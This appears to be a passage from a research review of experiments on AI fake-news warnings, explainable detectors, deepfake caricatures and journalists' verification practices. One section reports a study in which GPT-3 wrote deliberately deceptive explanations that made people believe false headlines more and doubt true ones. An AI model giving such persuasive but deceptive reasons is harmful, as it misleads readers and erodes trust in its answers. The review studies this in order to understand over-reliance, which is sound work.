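- "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm"
- the algorithm warning with a stated accuracy of 97%

The second experiment had 624 new participants. The researchers removed the news source from every headline and replaced the 97% warning with one that had a bar graph under it. The graph's three bars showed the algorithm's supposed ratings for the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and the truthfulness of the picture or video.

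| Warning | False stories judged inaccurate | True stories judged accurate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 72.6% | 39.7% | 1.17 |
| Fact-checkers | 79.2% | 45.1% | 1.37 |
| Algorithm | 71.7% | 38.4% | 1.12 |
| Algorithm, 97% accurate | 74.5% | 39.7% | 1.34 |
| Experiment 2: none | 70.1% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Algorithm | 73.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
| Algorithm with graph | 78.3% | 43.0% | 1.41 |

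The figures for true stories are low partly because participants answered "unsure" for about a third of them. Here d′ measures how well people tell false stories from true ones.

In the first experiment, only the fact-checkers' warning clearly increased correct answers, from 56% to 62% overall (p = 0.015). The gain was similar for false and true stories, so Seo and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of a warning as a sign that a story was true. This inference was reliable in the experiment because all the false stories had warnings and none of the true ones did.

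The fact-checkers' advantage disappeared in the second experiment, where the graph gave the highest d′ (p = 0.048 compared with no warning). The graph helped people reject false stories without making them more suspicious of true ones. People who saw the graph called 21% of the true stories inaccurate, the same share as people who saw no warnings.

Seo and colleagues conclude that a transparent algorithm is critical to helping people detect false news. That conclusion depends on comparing the graph with the plain algorithm warning, but they report only comparisons against no warning. The graph's lead over the plain warning was 0.15, with a standard error of roughly 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The graph may also have helped by giving readers information about the story's source, rather than by showing how the algorithm worked. In the first experiment, 59% of participants named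 the source as the main influence on their judgement. The second experiment hid the source, but one of the graph's bars rated its reliability.

The graph did little to increase trust in the warning. Of those who saw it, 11.9% trusted the warning "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 7.5% for the plain algorithm warning and 30.6% for the fact-checkers' warning. None of the warnings clearly changed how willing people were to share stories while the warnings were on display. The gains in detection were gone when participants judged new stories without warnings a few minutes later, and there was no sign of them after a week.

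### Bars that lowered belief in true stories

A follow-up, *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tested explanations more directly in three experiments with 2,692 people in total. Every false story about COVID-19 carried an AI warning, but only some participants also saw explanatory bars, which showed ratings for the story's content, its source and the user comments below it. Participants rated the accuracy of each story from 1 to 7.

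The first experiment used blue bars for credibility. People who saw them gave lower ratings overall (4.47 against 4.67). The drop was significant for true stories (p = 0.012), which had neither warnings nor bars, but not for false ones (p = 0.080). Seo and colleagues think participants learned from the bars what to look for, then used this to look for fakes that the AI had missed among the remaining stories.

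In the second experiment, a third group saw red bars for falsity:

| Display | False stories | True stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 3.17 | 5.48 | 2.31 |
| Warning and blue credibility bars | 3.22 | 5.41 | 2.19 |
| Warning and red falsity bars | 2.89 | 5.33 | 2.44 |

The red bars reduced belief in false stories, which Seo and colleagues count as a success for negative framing. Ratings of true stories also fell, by about half as much, though that drop was not significant (p = 0.066). The gap in ratings between true and false stories did not differ significantly between the displays, so there is no clear evidence that the red bars helped readers tell true stories from false ones.

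People also probably did not use the information in the bars. A story with credibility scores of 1, 2 and 4 out of 5 should have falsity scores of 5, 4 and 2. The researchers reused the same scores for both displays, so the red bars rated the false stories as less false than the blue bars implied. Readers still believed them less, perhaps because of the colour and the word "false".

Participants in the third experiment were told that the AI was either "pretty reliable" or "pretty unreliable". Calling it reliable raised the average rating of true stories from 5.35 to 5.68 but hardly changed the rating of false ones (2.14 against 2.16). This is consistent with readers treating a missing warning as evidence that a story was true, since a missing warning is stronger evidence when the AI seldom misses a fake. In all three experiments, people trusted the AI less when its warnings came with bars.

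### Does an explanation improve sharing?

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, asked 1,473 Americans to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of 20 stories, half of them false. One group saw no labels. The second saw a label on every false story, supposedly from a system that combines ratings by ordinary people with AI. The third saw the same label with an explanation of how the system works. They measured sharing discernment, the difference between the ratings for true and false stories.

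These averages are calculated from the published model, assuming that it codes false stories as 0 and true ones as 1:

| Display | False stories | True stories | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.20 | 3.47 | 0.27 |
| Label | 3.05 | 3.45 | 0.40 |
| Label with explanation | 3.04 | 3.52 | 0.48 |

Both kinds of label improved discernment. The explanation added another 0.08 points, but the estimated probability that it added nothing or did harm is 11%. Epstein and colleagues say a firm answer would need a larger study. By these estimates, the labels reduced sharing of false stories and left sharing of true stories almost unchanged. If the true/false variable is centred in the model, estimated sharing of true stories also falls, by 0.09 points with the plain label and 0.05 with the explained one.

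The experiment may have underestimated the value of explanations, because the plain-label group had also read a statement about the system before starting. Participants in that group were later more likely to remember a label with an explanation than one without. The explanation was also the same for every story, so it gave readers nothing specific to the headline that they could check. Because the labels were always right, anything that made people follow them more would have improved discernment. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two labelled groups.

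### Four detectors in a news feed

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, built working detectors and let them make mistakes. They trained four models on 4,638 headlines from Snopes and on related articles from Google searches. The interface combined the models' scores into one verdict, with an accuracy of 74% on test data. Each model contributed its own explanation:

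| Model | What the reader saw |
|---|---|
| Network trained on headlines | Coloured words in the headline |
| Network that weighs articles and sentences | A bar for each related article's importance, and the three most important sentences in an article |
| Decision trees imitating a deep network | A donut chart dividing the credit between headline, article text and source |
| Network that compares headline and articles | Coloured words in the articles |

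The 201 participants worked through a queue with equal numbers of true and false stories until they had shared 12 that they thought were true. They could also skip a story or report it as fake. One group had no AI, and another could open the AI's verdict and confidence. Three more groups also saw explanations. One saw the coloured words, one saw the charts and sentences, and one saw all of these. The AI was wrong on every fourth story.

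Without AI, 68.4% of the stories that people shared were true. Among people shown every explanation, the figure was 75.1%, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.050). This group was also better at reporting fake stories than people without AI, although about a quarter of the stories they reported were true. Explanations didn't significantly improve on the AI's verdict alone.

The coloured words had the largest effect on agreement with the AI. People who saw only coloured words agreed with 51% of its verdicts, compared with about 70% in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations help people avoid overtrust, because participants could see that the AI was judging stories by keywords. That interpretation would hold only if agreement dropped mainly for wrong verdicts, but they don't report right and wrong verdicts separately. If agreement dropped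 equally for both, people would reject about 5 more wrong verdicts and 14 more right ones per 100 stories.

Some of the drop in agreement may come from participants opening fewer verdicts rather than disagreeing with them. The measure counts a story as agreement only if the participant opened the verdict and gave the same answer, so someone who opened 70% of the verdicts and agreed with 73% of those would score 51%. The coloured-words group opened verdicts significantly less often than the group with every explanation.

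Every group also underestimated the AI's accuracy on average, which is further evidence that participants had not been trusting it too much. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, but the average estimate was 53% with the verdict alone and 59% with charts and sentences, while coloured words lowered it to 46%.

In *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 160 people using the same kind of interface estimated the AI's accuracy three times:

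| Change in estimated accuracy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Rose, then fell | 36.3% |
| Rose throughout | 23.6% |
| Fell throughout | 21.0% |
| Stayed the same | 10.8% |
| Fell, then rose | 8.3% |

How people's estimates changed depended on the explanation (p = 0.033). Most people who saw coloured words raised their estimate and then lowered it, while steady rises were more common with charts or with no explanation. Mohseni and colleagues interpret the rise and fall as overtrust that people later corrected. But the categories describe only the direction of change, so someone whose estimate went from 40% to 55% and back to 45% would count as having overtrusted the AI even if she underestimated it throughout.

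### When the warning is wrong

The detectors in these studies are outdated, since they were either imaginary or small networks from before chatbots could write a fact-check. Later experiments show the effects of wrong warnings more clearly, which matters for any detector that makes mistakes.

In 2023, Tafur and Sarkar, in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, showed 40 people 40 short articles, half of them with a verdict of real or fake from a simulated detector that was right 70% of the time. There were no explanations. The table shows how often people judged the articles correctly:

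| | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Correct verdict | 85.7% | 72.1% |
| Wrong verdict | 50.8% | 34.2% |
| All verdicts | 75.3% | 60.8% |

A wrong "fake" verdict lowered accuracy on true articles by 24 points, twice as much as a wrong "real" verdict lowered it on false ones. Each figure for wrong verdicts comes from only six articles, so a few unusual ones could have changed it. Overall, the verdicts raised accuracy by 12 points on false articles but only 3 on true ones.

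A detector can also be much less accurate on true stories than on false ones. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT 3.5, now long out of date, checked 40 political headlines. It identified 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. It called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 65%.

Explanations might help readers notice such mistakes, but the evidence so far is discouraging. An experiment with 180 people compared five kinds of explanation for automated fact-checks, including LIME, and the paper's title describes the benefits as "modest" (*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023)). For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested coloured words on 70 people, who judged 25 short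 news items before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong on 10 of them. The colours came from SHAP, which divides the classifier's score among the words.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched right advice | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Change in confidence (0 to 100) | +5.1 | +8.1 |

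The coloured words made almost no difference to people's answers, unlike the highlights in hotel reviews, which seem to have increased over-reliance. With this sample, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In both conditions, accuracy fell by four to five points after people saw the advice, although the high share of AI errors made a drop more likely than with a typical detector.

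Yao also had people reveal the coloured words three at a time. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its advice on 22% of trials, but the difference from showing all the words at once was inconclusive. Adding a note that the model may fail on satire or unfamiliar events reduced final agreement with wrong advice from 59% to 52%, and with right advice from 94% to 88%. These differences were also inconclusive, but they look more like general caution than an ability to spot errors.

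Three of the eight items with the lowest final accuracy were true stories that the AI had called fake. For example, accuracy on a story about blue-ringed octopus venom fell from 67% to 44%, averaged over all the displays.

Explanations in full sentences may be more persuasive than coloured words. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news for political or other bias with help from a language model, and relied on it more when it explained its answers. The researchers note that the effect might be weaker if participants had more opportunity to check the claims themselves, as a journalist would. They also used labels based on each article's publisher, so an answer that matched its label wasn't necessarily correct.

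### The name and wording on the label

Readers' greater trust in fact-checkers than in algorithms fits an earlier study by Yaqub and colleagues (2020), which found that labels naming fact-checkers or news media changed people's sharing the most, while labels naming AI were among the least effective. Epstein and colleagues suggest that familiarity could explain this result, since people had seen fact-checkers' labels before and had some idea how accurate they were. However, in a Pew survey that Epstein and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side.

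More definite wording seems to be better at reducing belief in false stories. Clayton and colleagues (2019), whose study Tafur and Sarkar summarise, found that the label "Rated false" reduced belief more than "Disputed" did. But Epstein and colleagues report that "Rated false" did not make people less willing to share those stories.

The qualities that make readers want to use a fake news detector may not help them judge news. In *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors*, Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023) showed 1,052 people an example of an explained verdict and asked for their opinions. Trust was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to use the detector, and those who saw it as competent, collaborative and able to work independently trusted it more. The survey didn't test whether people could catch errors, so a persuasive detector could have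 earned the same trust as an accurate one.

Readers partly treat "AI-generated" labels as warnings, even though the labels describe how a story was made and not whether it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that such labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. A newsroom that used AI only to tidy the wording of an accurate report could therefore make readers doubt the report by labelling it "AI-generated". A label that specified what the AI did might prevent some of that doubt.

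## Journalists and crowdworkers checking disinformation with AI help

Journalists check claims for a living, so they may need less help from an AI than other people and may notice more of its mistakes. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) gave the same news items to 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to test whether highlighted text or written reasons helped either group.

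### Three versions of a news dashboard

The researchers took eight news items about the environment, crime and gender from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. A simulated AI gave each item a truthfulness rating from 0 to 100%. The researchers made six ratings correct and two wrong, with one true item rated as fake and one fake item rated as true. They used clear-cut items for the two errors to make them easier to spot.

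Each participant worked with one version of a dashboard:

- **Rating only:** the item, its source and date, and the AI's rating
- **Highlights:** the same, with yellow on passages that bear on whether the item is true, blue-green on emotional language, and a label for how hard the text is to read
- **Written reasons:** the rating-only version with a short text explaining why the item is true or false

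People produced all of these explanations. The researchers marked the highlights by hand, and the written reasons are, in their words, an "idealistic version" of what a future AI might offer. The study therefore can't show how well explanations from LIME or a real language model would work.

Highlights only mark words already in the article, while a written reason can add facts from elsewhere, such as an organisation's denial that it made the announcement in the headline. If written reasons help more, this may be due more to the added evidence than to the format.

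### What happened to accuracy

Participants judged each item before they saw the AI's rating and again afterwards. The AI alone was right on 75% of the items.

| | Before the AI's rating | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers improved significantly, but the journalists did not (p = 0.72). These figures combine all three versions, so the crowdworkers' nine-point gain includes the effect of the rating itself.

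Crowdworkers also ended up more accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors. Someone who followed every AI rating would get six of the eight items right. If each item is scored as either right or wrong, crowdworkers' 82% accuracy equals about 6.6 correct items, so they overruled at least 28% of the wrong ratings. By the same calculation, journalists overruled at least 56%.

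According to the abstract, written reasons improved the crowdworkers' performance but did not influence the journalists'. The evidence that they helped crowdworkers is weaker than it sounds. Schmitt and colleagues compared the two groups within each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with written reasons (p = 0.32), so the researchers concluded that written reasons brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. But the difference was not significant with the rating alone either (p = 0.06), so by the same reasoning crowdworkers would have been close to the journalists' level without any explanation.

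A better test would compare crowdworkers who saw written reasons with those who saw only the rating. Each group had more than 130 people, but the published accuracy tests don't compare them. Written reasons may well have helped, and according to the paper's discussion they did, but these tests don't separate their effect from that of the rating.

The results for journalists are very weak evidence, because no version had more than ten of them. The paper gives the group sizes as 8, 9 and 10 in one place and as 10, 7 and 10 in another. If written reasons halved the journalists' errors, their accuracy would rise from 88% to 94%. But with nine journalists per group and eight items each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about five points. The study would probably not detect that improvement, so it can't show that explanations don't help journalists.

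The journalists may not have been typical either. Schmitt and colleagues recruited them through media outlets that work with their research institute, and some may have already read the fact-checks of these stories. Without AI help, these journalists were 15 points more accurate than the crowdworkers, but the comparison covers only eight items.

### Ratings of usefulness, understandability and trust

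Participants rated the system on seven-point scales after each item and again at the end. The table shows the average final ratings and which explanations raised them significantly compared with the rating-only version.

| | Crowdworkers | Journalists | Raised crowdworkers' ratings | Raised journalists' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 5.45 | 5.40 | Both | Both |
| Understandability | 5.43 | 5.12 | Written reasons | Both |
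| Trust | 5.10 | 5.21 | Both | Both |

Explanations made journalists trust the system more, but there is no sign that they made journalists more accurate. In the ratings after each item, however, journalists found both kinds of explanation useful but did not trust the AI significantly more. They trusted it less than crowdworkers did when they saw the AI's rating alone (p = 0.03) or highlights (p = 0.04), but not when they saw written reasons.

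Some of these increases were almost inevitable. The questionnaire asked whether "the presented explanations are comprehensible", but people in the rating-only group had no explanations to judge. The other groups may have given higher scores partly because they had noticed the explanations.

### Did people follow the wrong ratings?

Schmitt and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's rating. In most cases, the score is:

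s = (r₂ − r₁) / (a − r₁)

Here r₁ is the person's first rating, r₂ is the second and a is the AI's. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. Someone who starts at 30, sees an AI rating of 80 and changes her rating to 55 has moved halfway to the AI's rating, so her score is 0.5.

Both groups had significantly lower scores when the AI was wrong, and journalists moved much less towards the wrong ratings than crowdworkers did. The formula would produce some of the drop even if people didn't recognise the errors, because it divides how far someone moves by the gap between their first rating and the AI's. Suppose a woman rates a true story at 70, sees that the AI gives it 80, and moves to 80. Her score is 1. If she then rates an obvious fake at 10, sees an AI rating of 90, and moves to 20, her score is 0.125, although she moved ten points both times. The AI's errors were on clear-cut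 items, so its wrong ratings were probably far from most people's first answers, which lowers the score.

On the two items that the AI rated wrongly, both crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate after they saw its rating. The wrong ratings therefore probably misled some journalists about a clear-cut story.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written reasons led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. But they combined the three versions when comparing right and wrong ratings, so these comparisons can't show whether written reasons caused more over-reliance than the rating alone.

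The researchers also suggest that media literacy protects people, and say that journalists had significantly more of it. But the journalists' average literacy score was slightly lower, at 5.67 compared with 5.73 for crowdworkers. Participants rated their own skills, such as identifying misinformation in news, so the scores may reflect confidence more than ability. Journalists with higher scores had smaller losses on the wrongly rated items, but the 27 journalists were split into three literacy levels, some of which had only a few people.

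### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In practice, a language model would write the reasons, and these can be fluent even when its answer is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers. Each person judged 20 claims that other crowdworkers had based on facts from Wikipedia and written to be deceptive. The study used GPT-3.5, an outdated model that was right on 78% of the claims.

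| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI's answer and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| AI's reasons for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, AI's answer and reasons | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the AI's reasons (74%) as with the passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with the reasons and two and a half with the passages. But when the AI was wrong, people who read its reasons did worse than people who had no help.

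Whether the time saved is worth the risk depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much the errors matter. If people behaved the same way with a different model, they would judge claims more accurately on average with the AI's reasons than with the passages whenever the model was right on more than about 70% of claims. Newer models should do better than that. But people reading the AI's reasons would still be more likely to accept each remaining error than people reading the passages.

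Showing reasons for both sides reduced over-reliance, but accuracy fell by 14 points when the AI was right. The dissenting explanations for hotel reviews had a similar drawback. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model generated an explanation against the claim, which correctly ranked him fifth, and one supporting it, which repeated that he ranked third. A reader who saw only these two explanations couldn't tell which rank was right.

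Nobody in this experiment saw the AI's answer without reasons, so the answer alone might have misled people just as much. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without reasons in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with reasons, links to sources, both or neither. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

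| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Reasons made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often.

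This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking probably helped, but people who click may also be more careful. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, even when the answer was wrong. A system that cited unreliable pages would protect people less from wrong answers, and the links might just make it look more credible.

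In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately deceptive AI feedback in a preregistered experiment with 1,192 people. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia statements. Participants scored each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw AI feedback, and could then revise their score. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, another old model.

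A deceptive label without a reason raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). Deceptive reasons also lowered belief in true headlines more than labels alone did. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive reasons changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, a finding they used as the title of the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). But deceptive reasons had more room to change beliefs. If someone rates a false headline 2 out of 5, an honest reason can lower the score by only one point, while a deceptive reason can raise it by three. The comparison also wasn't preregistered.

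The trivia results also need caution because one example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counts the reply that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

### When readers notice a bad reason

In all three experiments, people sometimes rejected a wrong answer because the reason for it made no sense. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, 40.7% of correct rejections by people who saw only the AI's answer and reasons relied on a contradiction in the text. For example, the model labelled as false a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive reasons raised belief in false headlines less when the reasons didn't logically support the label, but found no clear effect for true headlines.

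In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the reasons given were contradictory and 83.3% of the time when they were consistent. One contradictory answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference.

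Contradictions are useful warnings, but readers can't count on a model to contradict itself when it is wrong. A better model may do so less often, which would make its remaining errors harder to notice.

These results support replacing coloured words with written reasons only if readers can check the facts in those reasons, for instance by following a link to a reliable record. Fok and Weld's account of verifiable explanations would predict this.

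### Twenty-four journalists and a deepfake detector

No experiment seems to have tested heatmaps with working editors. The closest is a role-playing study with 24 US journalists, which the University of Mississippi describes in *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). In invented breaking-news situations, the participants decided how to verify videos and whether to publish them. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for journalists.

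The journalists usually started with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles or were short of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

That last finding suggests that an editor who already suspects a video might take a heatmap's red patch on the speaker's mouth as confirmation and stop checking. But the study didn't compare people with and without an explanation, so it can't show whether a heatmap would make this more likely. It does show why a laboratory task may misrepresent newsroom work. Most participants in the experiments on faces and reviews had only the item and the AI's advice, while a journalist can call the person who filmed the video.

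### What newsrooms hear and use in 2026

Recent advice to newsrooms gives detectors a limited role. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* warned that detection had largely not kept up with image generators. In August 2026, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published its *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age*, based on a June workshop with New York University's journalism institute. The short guide advises journalists to use different tools at different stages and combine the results, rather than treat tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

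The guide separates authentication from verification. Authentication means checking where an item came from, such as whether an image is a real photograph and when it was taken. Verification means checking whether the item shows what people claim it shows. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the longer report behind the guide, gives the example of a photo of missile debris outside a school. Even if the photo is genuine, the debris may not come from the missile named in the caption. Reporters at The New York Times consulted experts to identify the debris.

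An AI-image detector and its heatmap can help only with authentication. If a real photo has a false caption, the detector may correctly label the photo "real", and a reader may wrongly take that as support for the caption.

The guide lists tools for images, audio, video and documents, but CITP has not tested all of them and does not endorse them. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes the other checks that newsrooms combine with a detector's score. Journalists look for the first post and signs of coordinated sharing, examine the file's metadata, check whether sound, lip movements and lighting are consistent, and compare the item with independent sources.

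Some newsrooms are also trying C2PA, a standard that attaches a secure record of a photo's origin and edits to the file. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that preserves these records internally but loses them at publication because its publishing software doesn't support the standard. Social media platforms also regularly remove these records, so a missing record is no evidence that a photo is fake. Even a complete record shows only which camera took the photo and how someone edited it.

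Watermarks have a similar limitation, because not finding one proves little. EBU Spotlight, a site of the European Broadcasting Union, notes that Google's SynthID works only on content made with Google's tools and can fail after heavy compression or editing. SynthID also missed a photo of a screen that showed a Google-generated image. Finding a watermark is still much stronger evidence than a red patch, because it directly indicates where the image came from. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) report in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that when a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread in July 2026, detection tools identified it by an invisible watermark that some AI generators add.

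Newer platforms put several kinds of evidence in one place. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a browser tool called the Verification Assistant. A journalist enters a web page's address, and the tool collects results from several text and media analyses in one dashboard. Journalists and fact-checkers helped design it, and the developers wanted it to provide more than a "fake" or "real" label.

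TrueMedia's *Tools* page describes a free platform, now at Georgetown University, that checks whether images and audio are AI-generated and whether text is true. It combines several detectors with human verification and reports accuracy figures, uncertainty and known limitations. TrueMedia says a person checks every decision a model makes.

Several detectors are more informative than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors are each wrong on 10% of photos. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one photo in a thousand. But if they all mistake the same compression traces for signs of AI generation, all three could be wrong on as many as one in ten. A journalist who sees three matching verdicts can't tell which case applies.

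A human check is also more valuable when the checker finds evidence the detectors didn't have, for example by finding the original post or speaking to the photographer. Someone who only looks at the photo and the detectors' results is in much the same position as the participants in the face experiments, who often accepted wrong advice.

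## Magnified artefacts, coloured words and plain-language displays

A heatmap shows a viewer where to look, but it doesn't make a flaw there easier to see. Several research groups have tried to fix this by exaggerating the flaw or describing it in words.

### Making a fake face ripple

In *Deepfake Caricatures*, Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022) showed three-second deepfake clips to crowdworkers, who painted over whatever looked unnatural. The researchers collected roughly 20,000 annotations on 1,800 videos, with about 11 people marking each video. They then trained a network to predict where people would paint. Its maps correlated with the human ones at 0.745, compared with 0.423 for a simple blob in the centre of the frame.

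The second step exaggerates movement in the regions on the map. The system turns each frame into a set of numbers, e, and compares it with the next frame. In simplified form:

new frame = eᵢ + α · A · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

Here A is the predicted map, which is high where people would see a flaw, and α sets the strength of the effect. Suppose a number describing the corner of the mouth changes from 10 to 12 between two frames, and α is 5. Where A is 0.2, the new value is 12, so the movement is unchanged. Where A is 1, the new value is 20, so the movement is five times as large. When the system turns the numbers back into video, the flawed parts of the face ripple and warp. Fosco and colleagues call the result a caricature.

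Researchers tested distortion on 400 videos, half of them fake, which people saw for between 300 milliseconds and 5 seconds. Viewers did no better than chance on unaltered fakes. Distortion raised the share of fakes they caught by 14 percentage points at 300 milliseconds and by 43 points at 5 seconds.

In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) repeated the test under conditions closer to ordinary browsing. The 913 participants watched silent 12-second clips and learned after each answer whether it was right. Half of the groups saw unaltered fakes and half saw distorted ones.

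| Viewing condition | Unaltered fakes caught | Distorted fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the videos fake, no time limit | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Only 20% of the videos fake | 54.8% | 94.9% |
| Two seconds per video | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| Heavily compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% |

These effects are very large, but every fake in the distorted groups rippled and no real video did. Participants got feedback after each answer, so they could learn within a few trials that a rippling face meant "fake". The 95% therefore measures how visible the signal is. Visibility matters because people easily overlook a text label on a busy screen, but the result doesn't show that participants became better at judging videos.

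A further experiment with 298 people tested whether viewers believe the signal. They rated how sure they were that a video was real or fake, saw a model's verdict, and could then change their rating, this time without feedback. Some read the verdict in a sentence, while others saw the video again, distorted if the verdict was "fake". For fakes that were easy to spot, final accuracy and confidence were similar in the two groups. For harder ones, people who saw the distorted video ended up more accurate (p = 0.010) and more confident (p = 0.030). They changed their ratings more often than people who read a sentence, though not by larger amounts.

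Even so, people who saw distorted fakes ended up judging only 64.4% of them correctly, although the model's verdicts were always right. People can evidently notice the distortion and still not accept the verdict. Those who were surer of their first answer changed it less often, but those who were more accurate at the start were no less likely to change theirs, so the people who ignored the model were not the ones who needed it least.

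### When the video is real

Neither paper tested what happens when the detector wrongly flags a real video and distorts it. Josephs and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the correct answers so that errors wouldn't affect how far people trusted each display. This was a reasonable way to compare two displays, but the gain in confidence was measured with a detector that made no mistakes. If distortion simply makes a verdict more convincing, it would also make people more confident when the verdict is wrong.

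The system can distort real videos, since the *Deepfake Caricatures* project page includes a "Caricature on Real". False alarms may also be common, because a smaller version of the detector had an AUC of only 0.729 (guessing gives 0.5) on the collection that supplied the videos for these experiments.

A much better detector would still lead viewers to reject many real videos when fakes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the real videos. It would distort 18 fakes and 49 real videos. If viewers called 95% of the distorted videos fake, they would correctly reject about 17 fakes and wrongly reject about 47 real videos.

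A wrongly distorted video could also do more harm than a misplaced red patch. A viewer can still see that the mouth under a red patch is ordinary. In a caricature, the mouth moves unnaturally, and the viewer cannot tell that the software added the movement unless she compares it with the original. A test of this danger would have to include distorted real recordings, which *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) treats as a category separate from deepfakes.

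Josephs and colleagues also warn that people who get used to obvious ripples may become less sensitive to the subtle flaws in fakes that the detector misses.

### Colouring words by how predictable they are

LIME marks the words that affected a classifier's score. *GLTR* (Giant Language Model Test Room; Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) instead colours each word by how predictable it is to a language model, and the reader decides whether a machine wrote the text.

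Given the beginning of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "The room was clean and the staff were", it might give "friendly" 40%, "helpful" 25% and "nocturnal" almost nothing. Programs that write text mostly choose words near the top of this list, while people more often choose something further down. *DeepTrust* (2022) describes three measurements that GLTR makes at each word:

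- the word's probability
- its rank in the list
- the entropy of the list, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible word

Entropy is high when many words would fit and low when the next word is nearly certain. It is 1 bit when only two words are possible and both are equally likely, and about 10 bits when 1,000 words are equally likely. A single predictable word means little, because many people would write "friendly" in that review. A long passage in which nearly every word comes from the top of the list is more suspicious.

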